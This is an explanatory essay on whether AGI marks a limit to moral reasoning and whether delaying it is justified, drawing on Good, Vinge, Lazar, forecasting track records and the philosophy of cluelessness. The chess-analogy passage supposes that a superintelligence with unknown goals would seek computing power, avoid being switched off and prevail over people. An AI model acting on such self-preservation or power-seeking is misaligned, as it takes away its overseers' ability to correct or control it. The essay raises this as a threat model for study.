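# Does moral reasoning stop at artificial general intelligence, and should its development be delayed?

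## What does it mean to call AGI a boundary for moral reasoning?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, at least as well as they do it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that many of the largest AI organisations now treat AGI as a concrete target for the next decade. People who think about the ethics of building AGI disagree about how much weight it deserves. Some hold that its arrival is a boundary past which present moral reasoning gives no guidance, so AGI should not dominate what we do now. Others hold that its arrival is the most important moral event there will be, and that hastening or delaying it matters more than almost anything else.

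AGI has competing definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several of them. One, from OpenAI's founding charter, is economic and leaves open which tasks count. Another, common in surveys of experts, requires that machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses tests from human psychology and requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The choice of definition matters less for the moral question than one might expect, because people already manage to reason morally about billions of minds at roughly that level.

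Most claims that AGI is a boundary for moral reasoning rest on the next stage, superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual field. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggests it would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues compare it with large organisations of people, which they say it would outperform.

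An intelligence explosion is one fast way to get from AGI to superintelligence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. AI systems that can do AI research add to the research workforce, which then builds better systems that make the workforce larger and faster still. But good ideas also get harder to find, which slows progress. Chan and colleagues measure the balance with a single number, which is above 1 if the extra labour wins and progress speeds up, and below 1 if progress fades. They cite historical estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, but the 90% intervals for two of the three extend below 1, and shortages of computing power or data could still stall the process. They judge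 that the gains from automated research have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

### Where the image comes from

The image of a boundary dates from the 1950s. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation, so the wording may not be von Neumann's, and it does not mention intelligent machines. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann directly on a more modest worry, that later generations might stop valuing abstract science: "The interests of humanity may change". The paragraph therefore already considers changes both in the course of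 events and in what people care about.

The statistician Good (1965) introduced the machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Chalmers ends his quotation there, but Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, includes the rest of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That is a major condition, and people would have to settle it beforehand.

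Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He meant engineering principles, not moral ones. He saw no conflict between this uncertainty about later machines and his claim, at the start of the same summary, that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity". In his 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he defined it as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reported that writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

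Near the end of the essay, Vinge said he thought the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds that communicate through narrow channels, while the new minds might merge, copy themselves and swap parts. But he believed that some notions of ethics would still apply. He saw an early hint of them in a rule he attributed to Good, that people should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. Although he thought nobody could prevent the Singularity, he held that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", and he did not conclude that acting beforehand is pointless.

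The word itself comes from mathematics, and the mathematics is worth a look because it supports less than the image suggests. Let $A$ be the capability of an AI system and suppose it grows according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r.$$

With $r = 1$ this is ordinary exponential growth, which is fast but never reaches infinity. With $r$ above 1, $A$ reaches infinity at a finite date, called the singularity. For $r = 2$ the solution is $A(t) = A_0/(1 - kA_0t)$, where $A_0$ is the starting level, and the singularity comes when the denominator hits zero at $t = 1/(kA_0)$. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The sensible reading, which physicists often adopt for their own singularities, is that the model must fail before that date and some process outside the model must take over. Ord also shows that capability can grow faster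 than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, for instance if $dA/dt = A\log A$.

A singularity in an equation is a limit on that equation. If a forecaster's curve goes vertical in some future year, the forecaster learns that the curve can't be used there, but learns very little about whether other ways of thinking also fail. Chalmers noticed that people use the word "singularity" in a loose sense for rapid change with unpredictable consequences, in a strict sense for the jump to infinity, and in what he calls the core sense for Good's loop of machines building better machines. Only the loose sense involves unpredictability, which doesn't depend on speed, since an intelligence explosion could in principle be quite predictable and even slow change can be hard for anyone to foresee.

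Genewein and colleagues suggest that a series of transformative changes across many areas of science and technology may be a more accurate picture than one large step when AGI appears, so there may be no single line to cross.

### Three claims that the image runs together

People who call AGI a boundary for moral reasoning may mean any of three things. The prediction claim is that we cannot foresee what follows AGI well enough to guide present choices. The application claim is that present moral principles would no longer fit the world after AGI, because the conditions they assume would no longer hold. The authority claim is that a superintelligence would understand morality so much better than we do that its judgements would supersede our present ones.

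The prediction, application and authority claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true without the others. Suppose a family is about to emigrate. If they know nothing about their destination, they cannot plan for it, but honesty and care for their children may bind them there exactly as at home, and the locals may be no wiser than they are. In that case only the prediction claim is true. Now suppose they have a perfect guidebook to a country where nobody owns anything and nobody is their moral superior. They can foresee their life there in detail, but their rules about theft have nothing to apply to, so only the application claim is true. Finally, suppose the guidebook describes a country much like home, whose inhabitants have thought far longer and better about right and wrong and would convince any newcomer that his views on punishment were mistaken. His old principles still apply there,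 but they are wrong, so only the authority claim is true.

The AI cases follow the same pattern. An economist might not know whether AGI will bring shared wealth or a dictatorship, but still know which would be worse. An engineer might correctly predict that software minds will copy themselves a thousand times in a morning, but not know what "one person, one vote" would then require. A superintelligence might reason about morality better than any human in a world that is otherwise familiar and easy to forecast.

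Separating the claims also shows a tension between them. To assert the application claim, a person has to know which conditions would be gone after AGI. Vinge could argue that the old frame would not fit only because he had a view about how the new minds would communicate. The authority claim depends on a forecast that greater intelligence will bring greater moral insight, and Chalmers lists the relation between intelligence and value among the matters that still need thought. A person can hold modest versions of all three claims, but someone who holds the strongest version of the prediction claim, that nothing can be known about the world after AGI, has no grounds for the other two.

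### From the claims to a conclusion about the present

People often conclude that AGI should not dominate present decisions, and they can start from any of the three. The philosopher Seth Lazar's idea of a technological horizon belongs with the first, and talk of an "ethical event horizon" belongs with the third. Each route to the conclusion needs a further premise. The first needs the premise that consequences nobody can foresee should drop out of a decision, the second that principles which will not fit later are no guide to what we do before then, and the third that one may set a question aside because a better judge is coming. All of these premises are contestable, and a person could accept everything Vinge says about the opaque wall and still reject them all.

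The opposing view is that AGI is the central moral event. Chalmers argues that a singularity would be one of the most important events in the history of the planet. He lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among its possible benefits, and an end to the human race among its dangers. He says even a small chance of a singularity is reason to ask whether we can influence the outcome. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could be the most consequential technological development in history, and they want governments to prepare for one urgently.

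Neither Chalmers nor Chan and colleagues claim to know how things will turn out. Their case requires only that some outcomes are recognisably terrible or wonderful and that present action can change how likely each is. Genewein and colleagues come close to the prediction claim when they warn that, under exponential or faster growth, a median forecast may tell a decision-maker little. But a list of things that could go wrong can still be very useful when the median forecast is not. Much of the dispute is therefore about what can be justified without knowing the outcome, since the participants are about equally ignorant of it.

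Whether AGI should be delayed depends on whether moral reasoning can extend past it, because we can judge a delay only if we can say something about what is being delayed. Suppose a stationmaster wants to hold a train for an hour. If the train is carrying medicine to an epidemic, the delay is harmful, but if a bridge down the line has washed away, it may save everyone aboard. A passenger who insists that nothing can be known about what lies ahead has no grounds to object or agree. He also can't treat leaving on time as the safe default, since he knows no more about the outcome of leaving than of waiting.

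According to Chan and colleagues, an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but it could also leave humanity without control over superhuman systems or give one state or company power that nobody can check. These are all claims about what lies beyond the supposed boundary. Without them, we could weigh only the effects of the pause itself, such as lost revenue or calmer politics. Even deaths during the pause count against it only if AGI would have prevented some of them, which is also a claim about what lies beyond the boundary.

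Weighing a delay requires a few terms from moral philosophy. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If a ferry carrying 200 people has a 1% chance of sinking in tonight's storm and killing everyone aboard, the expected loss from sailing is two lives (0.01 × 200). The captain can compare that loss with the harm of getting 200 people home tomorrow instead of tonight.

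An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. It differs from an ordinary disaster in that humanity could never recover. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would qualify even if nobody died.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in present choices or, in its strong form, the decisive ones. For example, a town choosing where to bury poisonous waste might have a cheap site that will leak in three hundred years. Almost everyone the leak would harm is not yet born, and a longtermist would give their illnesses great weight in today's vote.

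The last two terms concern who counts. On a person-affecting view, outcomes are better or worse only for particular people, which in this debate usually means people now alive. On an impersonal view, adding good lives to the world counts in favour of an outcome, whoever lives them. If a couple decide against having another child, on the first view nobody has lost anything by not being born, while on the second the happy life the child could have had was a reason to have the child, though other reasons may outweigh it.

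The same difference can reverse a verdict on delay. If the world waits thirty years for a safer AGI, a woman of eighty may lose everything that AGI could have done for her, and many millions of people are in her position. If only people now alive count, as in one version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, the decision depends only on what she and others now alive stand to gain or lose. Her loss is just as real on an impersonal view, but that view also weighs the lives of everyone who might come after her.

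## How far ahead can the consequences of AGI be foreseen?

Every large technology has had effects that nobody foresaw, so anyone who makes the prediction claim about AGI needs to explain why foresight fails there in particular. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, isolated the usual reason in a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Annoyed that people had mixed up several ideas about the singularity, he sorted them into three schools and gave each a core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

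The accelerating change school's core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, which let us predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. The event horizon school's core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and once technology improves on them, the future will be far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. The intelligence explosion school builds on Good's loop of machines designing better machines. Its strong claim is that the loop runs away and reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits.

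Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support each other, while the strong ones tend to contradict each other. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is trying to predict what minds smarter than his own will do, which the event horizon school says is impossible. He is also assuming that those minds won't speed up the trend. The prediction claim depends on the strong form of the event horizon view, because we might still be able to say a good deal about a future that is merely weird.

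### Chess moves and chess results

The argument for absolute unpredictability is an analogy with chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. To predict its moves, you would have to play as well as it did. By the same reasoning, nobody could predict the actions of a superhuman intelligence without matching its intelligence.

A club player can't predict Deep Blue's move in every position, because if she could, she could play those moves herself and would be as strong as Deep Blue. But she can predict that Deep Blue will beat her without knowing any of its moves. The engineers who built Deep Blue had good grounds to expect that it would beat nearly anyone, even though none of them could have beaten Kasparov.

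Chess organisations make this kind of forecast with a formula. If one player leads another by $D$ points in the Elo rating system, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

An Elo lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula uses no information about moves. As the gap widens, the weaker player finds the stronger player's moves harder to guess, but the result becomes more certain.

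The formula works only because everyone knows what the stronger player wants. If a grandmaster might be trying to win, to lose, or to prolong the game, onlookers can no longer forecast the result. They can still predict that, against a weak opponent, she will probably achieve whichever of these she wants. They can also predict a little about her methods, since whatever her plan is, she will want time on her clock and will try not to be removed from the hall.

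A superintelligence with unknown goals would put us in the position of onlookers at a grandmaster's chess game. We could not predict what kind of world it would bring about, but we could predict that it would tend to prevail where its goals conflicted with ours. We could also predict that it would have reason to acquire computing power and avoid being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. These predictions assume that the system pursues goals persistently, which its designers might be able to prevent. They also assume that skill settles the outcome. Chess has no luck and no hidden information, but a grandmaster has no advantage at roulette, and much of the world is somewhere between the two.

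So the chess example supports a warning about what could go wrong under stated conditions, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast of what will happen. The goals that people build into such a system also matter a great deal, because the result depends on them.

### Lazar's technological horizon

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, defends forecasts of this conditional kind in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He concedes that people who predict the social effects of technology have a bad record. Early writers about the internet thought it would unavoidably trap people in filter bubbles, and when capable language models appeared, some people predicted that synthetic content would destroy democratic institutions by itself. Lazar blames technological determinism, the habit of predicting outcomes from the technology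 alone and ignoring the people and institutions that adopt it.

He would give up overall predictions and ask only what hazards and opportunities would arise, given our current institutions, from capabilities that plausible extensions of today's AI might acquire. A hazard here is a feature that makes a bad outcome more likely without making it inevitable. A surveyor who marks a house as standing on a flood plain has correctly identified a hazard even if the house never floods.

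Lazar's example is the language model agent, a system that uses a language model to reason and carries out complex tasks without direct supervision. Such agents would enter an economy dominated by a few large platform companies, and they would enable whoever they act for to do more. He therefore expects them to create pressure towards further concentration of power, though he does not claim that power will in fact become more concentrated.

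The technological horizon is the boundary of the possible worlds we can reasonably understand from what we now know about AI systems and our social, political and economic structures. A forecaster who lets the social setting vary freely has to invent a whole society as well as a machine. If the machine is purely hypothetical, almost nothing constrains her speculation, and she can influence the machine only by stopping AI research.

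It is harder to tell whether AGI falls inside this horizon. Lazar defines transformative AI as AI that causes rapid, radical change in nearly every sector of society and has unprecedented capabilities that are hard to anticipate. He says that whether we can do ethics about it in advance depends on two questions: should we expect it to arise from systems relevantly similar to today's, and will society at large still be broadly like today's when it arrives? Someone who answers no to both should conclude that this work is neither feasible nor urgent.

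Lazar answers yes to both, though he thinks reasonable experts can disagree. He sees a non-trivial chance of transformative AI within a decade. If it arrives that soon, he expects it to resemble present systems at least as closely as DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, resembles OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. He also thinks society is comparatively stable at the large scale, and that today's leading companies will probably build transformative AI, so people can influence its design now.

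Lazar's comparison with GPT-2 supports a weaker conclusion than he draws from it. Similar architecture gives us places to intervene, but it is a weak basis for forecasting capabilities. An engineer who understood GPT-2 perfectly in 2019 would have known a lot about how R1 would be built, but very little about what it would be able to do. Lazar himself recalls that many people once thought true linguistic competence would require AGI.

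Both of his questions also concern the moment when transformative AI arrives. Even if the answer to both is yes, we could only say what it would do to the institutions that exist at that point, and those institutions would then start to change. Lazar recognizes this difficulty, and says that if AI will affect everything, holding the rest of the world constant becomes the greater risk. He suggests tracing how AI would drive change from our present society to new forms, rather than simply imagining life a decade later. How far anyone can trace this is unclear, and Lazar himself points out that our political theories assume rough equality among persons, which such a world might not have.

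His more cautious method is to examine a developer's stated aim, which requires hardly any forecasting. A superintelligence could be perfectly safe and still deprive the public of control over collective decisions. A company that aims to build one without considering how the public would keep control of it is therefore already putting democracy at risk.

### The case against looking that far

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann argues that conditional reasoning about the future tends to go wrong in a particular way. A speaker begins with "if" and a remote possibility, continues with "then" and a consequence that needs attention, and by the end of the sentence treats the possibility as inevitable. Nordmann was writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, but the pattern he describes is general.

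Nordmann's clearest example concerns immortality. He accepts that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objects when this is shortened to the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, which leaves out the probability that the research will succeed.

Nordmann thinks this does damage because ethical concern is scarce, and people who devote it to incredible futures neglect technologies that are already changing their lives. He contrasts it with global warming, where the public and politicians first became convinced that the trend was real, without assuming any breakthroughs, and only then looked for ways to slow it. He accuses Bostrom of skipping the first step. Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well prove false, so we should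 consider the alternative. Nordmann reads this as treating two possibilities as equally likely because neither is certain. That seems uncharitable, since Bostrom concluded only that the alternative deserves attention.

Lazar replies that attention isn't a fixed stock, that whether one cause takes attention from another is an empirical matter, and that future harms might be more serious than present ones. He also says that conditional projections cannot plausibly feed hype. Nordmann's argument is stronger on this last point, because all his examples are of people who started with a conditional claim and lost track of the condition.

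People who write about an intelligence explosion have accepted some of this. Muehlhauser (2012) cites Nordmann when declining to tell detailed stories about the future, arguing that a story with many steps is improbable even if each step is probable. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all ten happening is only about 35%.

By Nordmann's own standards, AGI looks like a more reasonable extrapolation today than it did in 2007. He says that one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that somebody funds research based on it, and large companies now fund work explicitly aimed at AGI. His objection still has force against longer chains of predictions. "If we build AGI, it will cure ageing, so anyone who delays it is killing people" has the same form as the argument he criticised. Anyone who uses it in the debate about delay should give a probability for each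 step.

Bostrom (2007) argues in *Technological Revolutions* that the long-term effects of such revolutions are unpredictable and that it is unclear how much any person's choices contribute to them. He adds that these revolutions change culture and perhaps even human nature, as well as material conditions. An assessor may therefore be wrong about both what will happen and what the people affected will want.

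*Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), a summary of the argument, proposes testing our methods on past revolutions. Agriculture greatly increased the population, but nutrition and quality of life fell, at least at first. Printing contributed to the Reformation and the scientific revolution, and a few centuries later an improved version of it was used to mass-produce *Mein Kampf*.

In the case of printing, a careful observer in Gutenberg's workshop could have worked out that books would become cheap, that copyists would lose work, and that the Church would find it harder to control what people read. He could not have foreseen the wars of religion, let alone Hitler. So he could have listed the hazards and opportunities fairly well but had no hope of predicting the overall result. Bostrom thinks such comparisons would make us more modest about long-term prediction and draw our attention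 to effects we tend to miss. These include effects on culture, the balance of power and people's preferences, and perhaps most importantly the further technologies that the first one makes possible. That last effect makes the consequences of AGI especially hard to predict, since inventing further technologies is much of what people want it for.

### How forecasts of AI have done

Since 2022, forecasters have made enough precise predictions about AI for others to grade. That year the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some experts in the subject and others "superforecasters" with a record of accurate prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes are now known.

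Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that result and the results of three language and mathematics tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Across all the questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules which assume that nothing changes or that current trends continue.

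Most importantly for AGI, the institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. So far, then, a good record of predicting next year's test scores is little help in deciding whose view of the long run to trust.

The institute has since set up a standing panel on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. But the panel has underestimated AI progress at least once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.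 GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15, so the jump is less dramatic than it sounds.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the opposite error. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaged over categories. Counting each of the 15 quantitative predictions equally gave 75%, but 7 of them concerned computing power, and the group did not want those to dominate. It judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace.

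The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the grades cover only the opening months of the scenario. They show that the group was roughly right about the direction of events in 2025, but they fall far short of confirming the superintelligence at the end. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* also noted that nobody can grade the claims about whether the AI shares human goals until something goes seriously wrong.

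The most useful comparison comes from a survey that asked the same people about capabilities and about effects on society. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, mostly early in their careers and mostly expecting very rapid progress. The last column below divides the actual change by the change the median forecaster expected, so 1 is a perfect forecast.

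| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual ÷ expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
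| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The capability forecasts were decent, but the two social forecasts were poor, one too high and the other too low. The starting levels were imperfect, because a stronger model came out while people were still answering and the revenue figure was some months old. Even with the right starting figure, the revenue forecast would have been too low, since a forecaster who tripled that figure would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

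Two questions are a small sample, but there are reasons to expect the same pattern elsewhere. A test score depends on the machine and the test, while revenue and public concern also depend on the decisions of millions of customers and voters. Epoch AI adds that forecasters have less good data on revenue and public concern. Forecasts can also change what people do. Researchers warned early that machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and Lazar credits them with reducing the harm, because developers listened and amended their systems. A warning that works will later look like a false prediction, so warnings about society are hard to grade fairly.

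### Whether AI in late 2026 still fits Lazar's test

The argument in Lazar's April 2025 essay depends on future AI continuing to resemble the systems he knew. So far it mostly has. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77* covers releases from summer 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. All three come from companies or product lines he would have recognised.

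However, the systems can now do much more. Lazar treated an agent that can use a computer about as well as a competent person as one of several open futures. During 2025, the best score on OSWorld's simple computer tasks rose from about a quarter to nearly three quarters. His kind of analysis is well suited to such changes because he asked what would follow in each of those futures without predicting which one would occur.

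His assumption that we know whom to influence has held up less well. The AI Futures Project had expected the leading company to be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals and now estimates a lead of 0 to 2 months. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, finds one clear error, the prediction that open-source models would fade. If many developers are close to the frontier and some give their models away, persuading a few companies to design carefully achieves less.

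The resemblance could also end quickly. Chan and colleagues think automated AI research is probably getting close to becoming self-reinforcing. If AI systems begin to design their successors, those successors may be unlike anything people have studied, and this would happen just before the period we most want to foresee. Answering yes to Lazar's question about similarity is well supported for the next few generations of systems, but less so for each one after that.

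### What can be foreseen

Hazards are the easiest consequences to foresee, because identifying one requires knowing only a capability and the setting in which it might be used. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework listed the danger that a model might help people with only basic training create biological or chemical weapons. The timing was harder to predict. Epoch AI reports that the median forecaster in its survey gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of this danger from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did raise it.

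Incentives are also fairly easy to foresee. As in the chess example, we can predict results when we know what the players want, and we know a good deal about what companies and governments want. A company has a strong reason to replace its staff if software can do the same work at a tenth of the cost, and a government has a strong reason to hurry if it believes a rival is close to a decisive weapon. These forecasts hold as long as people and their institutions make the decisions. If power passes to systems whose goals we don't know, we can no longer predict results this way.

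Some losses are foreseeable because they close off whatever would have come later. A forecaster can know that human extinction would end people's part in the next thousand years without knowing what those years would have held. Lock-in, in which a state of affairs becomes practically permanent, is less certain. A ruler with an army of obedient machines might stay in power indefinitely, but people have often thought regimes permanent shortly before they fell. Anyone who predicts lock-in therefore needs to explain why the usual causes of collapse would be missing.

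Nobody can say which inventions AGI would lead to, what people would value after living with it for a generation, or what a particular superintelligence would choose to do. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also have wide margins of error. Most importantly, nobody can add up AGI's good and bad effects over centuries, just as Gutenberg's contemporaries could not have done so for printing. The prediction claim is right on that point, and we therefore face the problem that philosophers call cluelessness, which is being unable to say, even in expectation, which of two acts has the better consequences overall.

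## Should consequences that nobody can foresee be left out of a decision?

People who think AGI should have little weight in present decisions often argue from its unpredictability. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can foresee the effects that today's choices will have after AGI arrives.
2. Effects that nobody can foresee either cancel out or give no reason to prefer one choice to another.
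3. So only the effects that a choice has before AGI arrives should guide it.
4. So AGI should have little weight in what we decide now.

The opening premise could mean that nobody can predict what will happen after AGI, which is true. It could also mean that nobody can tell whether a choice makes any later outcome more or less likely, which is a much stronger claim and probably false. A doctor who persuades a patient to stop smoking can't say when he will die or of what, but she knows that quitting makes him likely to live longer. Some choices about AGI also change the odds in a direction we can foresee. A developer that checks whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon probably makes such an attack a little less likely, whatever else happens.

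The word "foresee" is ambiguous, which matters because calculating expected value requires only probabilities. If "foresee" means "predict", the premise about cancelling effects implies that probabilities alone give us no reason to act, so the chance of a crash would be no reason to wear a seat belt. If it means "know which outcomes become more likely", that premise is more plausible, but the first premise then needs a defence that few people give.

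The final step also has a gap, because the effort to build AGI has large effects before AGI exists, for instance on jobs, electricity supplies and the attitudes of rival governments. Someone who ignored everything that happens after AGI arrives might still have to think about AGI a good deal.

### Do unforeseeable effects cancel out?

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that consequences cannot guide our choices, because we are ignorant of nearly all of them. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates the problem with a story from a German priest, Max Tremmel, who said that his predecessor at Passau cathedral had, as a boy, rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

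Lenman's point also applies to trivial acts. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay her, yourself and many strangers by a few seconds. Some of those strangers will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds changes which child they conceive. That child and all its descendants will spend their lives doing things that the other child would not have done. The total effect on the world will almost certainly be larger than the benefit to the old lady, and you have no idea whether it will be good or bad.

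*Cluelessness* (Hilary Greaves, 2016) argues that we cannot assume the unforeseeable effects of an act will die away or balance out. The number of people who owe their existence to a small delay grows with each generation, which counts against the suggestion by the philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart that effects die away like ripples on a pond. The mathematics of random walks shows why other philosophers are wrong to suggest that the good and bad effects will balance out. If an act has $n$ later effects, each independently as likely to add one unit of value as to subtract one, the average size of the total is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. For 10,000 effects that is about 80 units, and for a million it is about 800. The effects partly offset each other, but the total tends to move further from zero as they accumulate.

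Greaves accepts that we therefore can't know which of two acts will actually turn out better, but she denies that this should trouble us when we choose. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. If each story has probability $\varepsilon$ and the dictator does harm $D$, the difference they make to the expected value of helping is $-\varepsilon D + \varepsilon D = 0$, even though the actual effects will not cancel. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness.

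Greaves's reply relies on a principle of indifference, which tells us to give two possibilities equal probability if we have no more evidence for one than for the other. Lenman rejects the principle, which does contradict itself in its general form. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, the principle gives red a probability of one half when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth when you list ten colours. Greaves answers that only the unrestricted principle fails and that medical statistics already depends on some restricted version of it, although she admits that nobody knows exactly how to state the restrictions. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. Greaves's treatment of the old lady still seems right, because the two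 stories about the dictator match in every detail that anyone could have evidence about.

The argument from unpredictability is therefore right that some unforeseeable effects cancel out, but these would cancel out in any century, with or without AGI. The argument holds for choices about AGI only if their effects are symmetric in the same way, and many of those effects are not.

### What if there are reasons on both sides?

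In Greaves's complex cases, by contrast, we have some reason to think that one act's less foreseeable consequences will tend to be much better than another's, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. The number of children's lives it saves directly is fairly well measured. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and researchers disagree about whether it eventually makes the population larger or smaller. People also disagree about whether a larger population would be good. Free nets from abroad might also weaken the pressure on local governments to provide health care. These arguments depend on different facts, so they aren't mirror images of each other, as the two stories about the dictator are. No principle requires us to give a claim a probability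 of one half just because the arguments about it are inconclusive.

A one-year pause in training large AI models is another such case. The pause might give researchers time to make the next models safer, but it might also let a less careful developer take the lead. How much weight to give each possibility depends on how fast safety research moves, who would obey the pause, and how careful the developers who ignored it would be.

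Greaves and Mogensen both explore the idea that, in such cases, a rational person should have imprecise probabilities. Instead of one probability for each possibility, she has a whole set of them, containing every assignment that her evidence fails to exclude. Suppose an official is considering a policy that does 100 units of good if it works and 100 units of harm if it backfires. If it works with probability $p$, its expected value is

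$$100p - 100(1-p) = 200p - 100.$$

If her evidence supports any value of $p$ from 0.4 to 0.7, the expected value could be anything from −20 to +40, and she can't rank the policy against doing nothing. This differs from a tie, which a certain bonus of 5 units for adopting the policy would break. Here the bonus only shifts the range to between −15 and +45, so she still can't rank the policy.

Philosophers disagree about what the official may do. Mogensen explores the maximality rule, which permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability assignment in the set. This rule permits her to adopt the policy or leave it alone. Greaves also considers a stricter rule, which permits an act only if no alternative has a higher expected value on any assignment in the set. This rule forbids both options, since each does worse than the other on some assignment. Greaves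 thinks the most promising view is that there is no definite fact about whether either option is permissible, which would explain why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

Mogensen applies the maximality rule to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell, the Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that someone who wants only to do the most good, and who takes the indirect effects seriously, need not prefer either charity. He considers the maximality rule too plausible to dismiss, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

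This result counts against the argument from unpredictability. Saving a life plainly does more good in the near term than granting a wish, and that difference would settle the choice if unforeseeable effects gave no reasons. On Mogensen's account, it doesn't settle the choice because of those effects. So a person who sets AGI aside because he is clueless about its consequences can't simply fall back on nearer consequences, since cluelessness about the whole outcome undermines those comparisons too.

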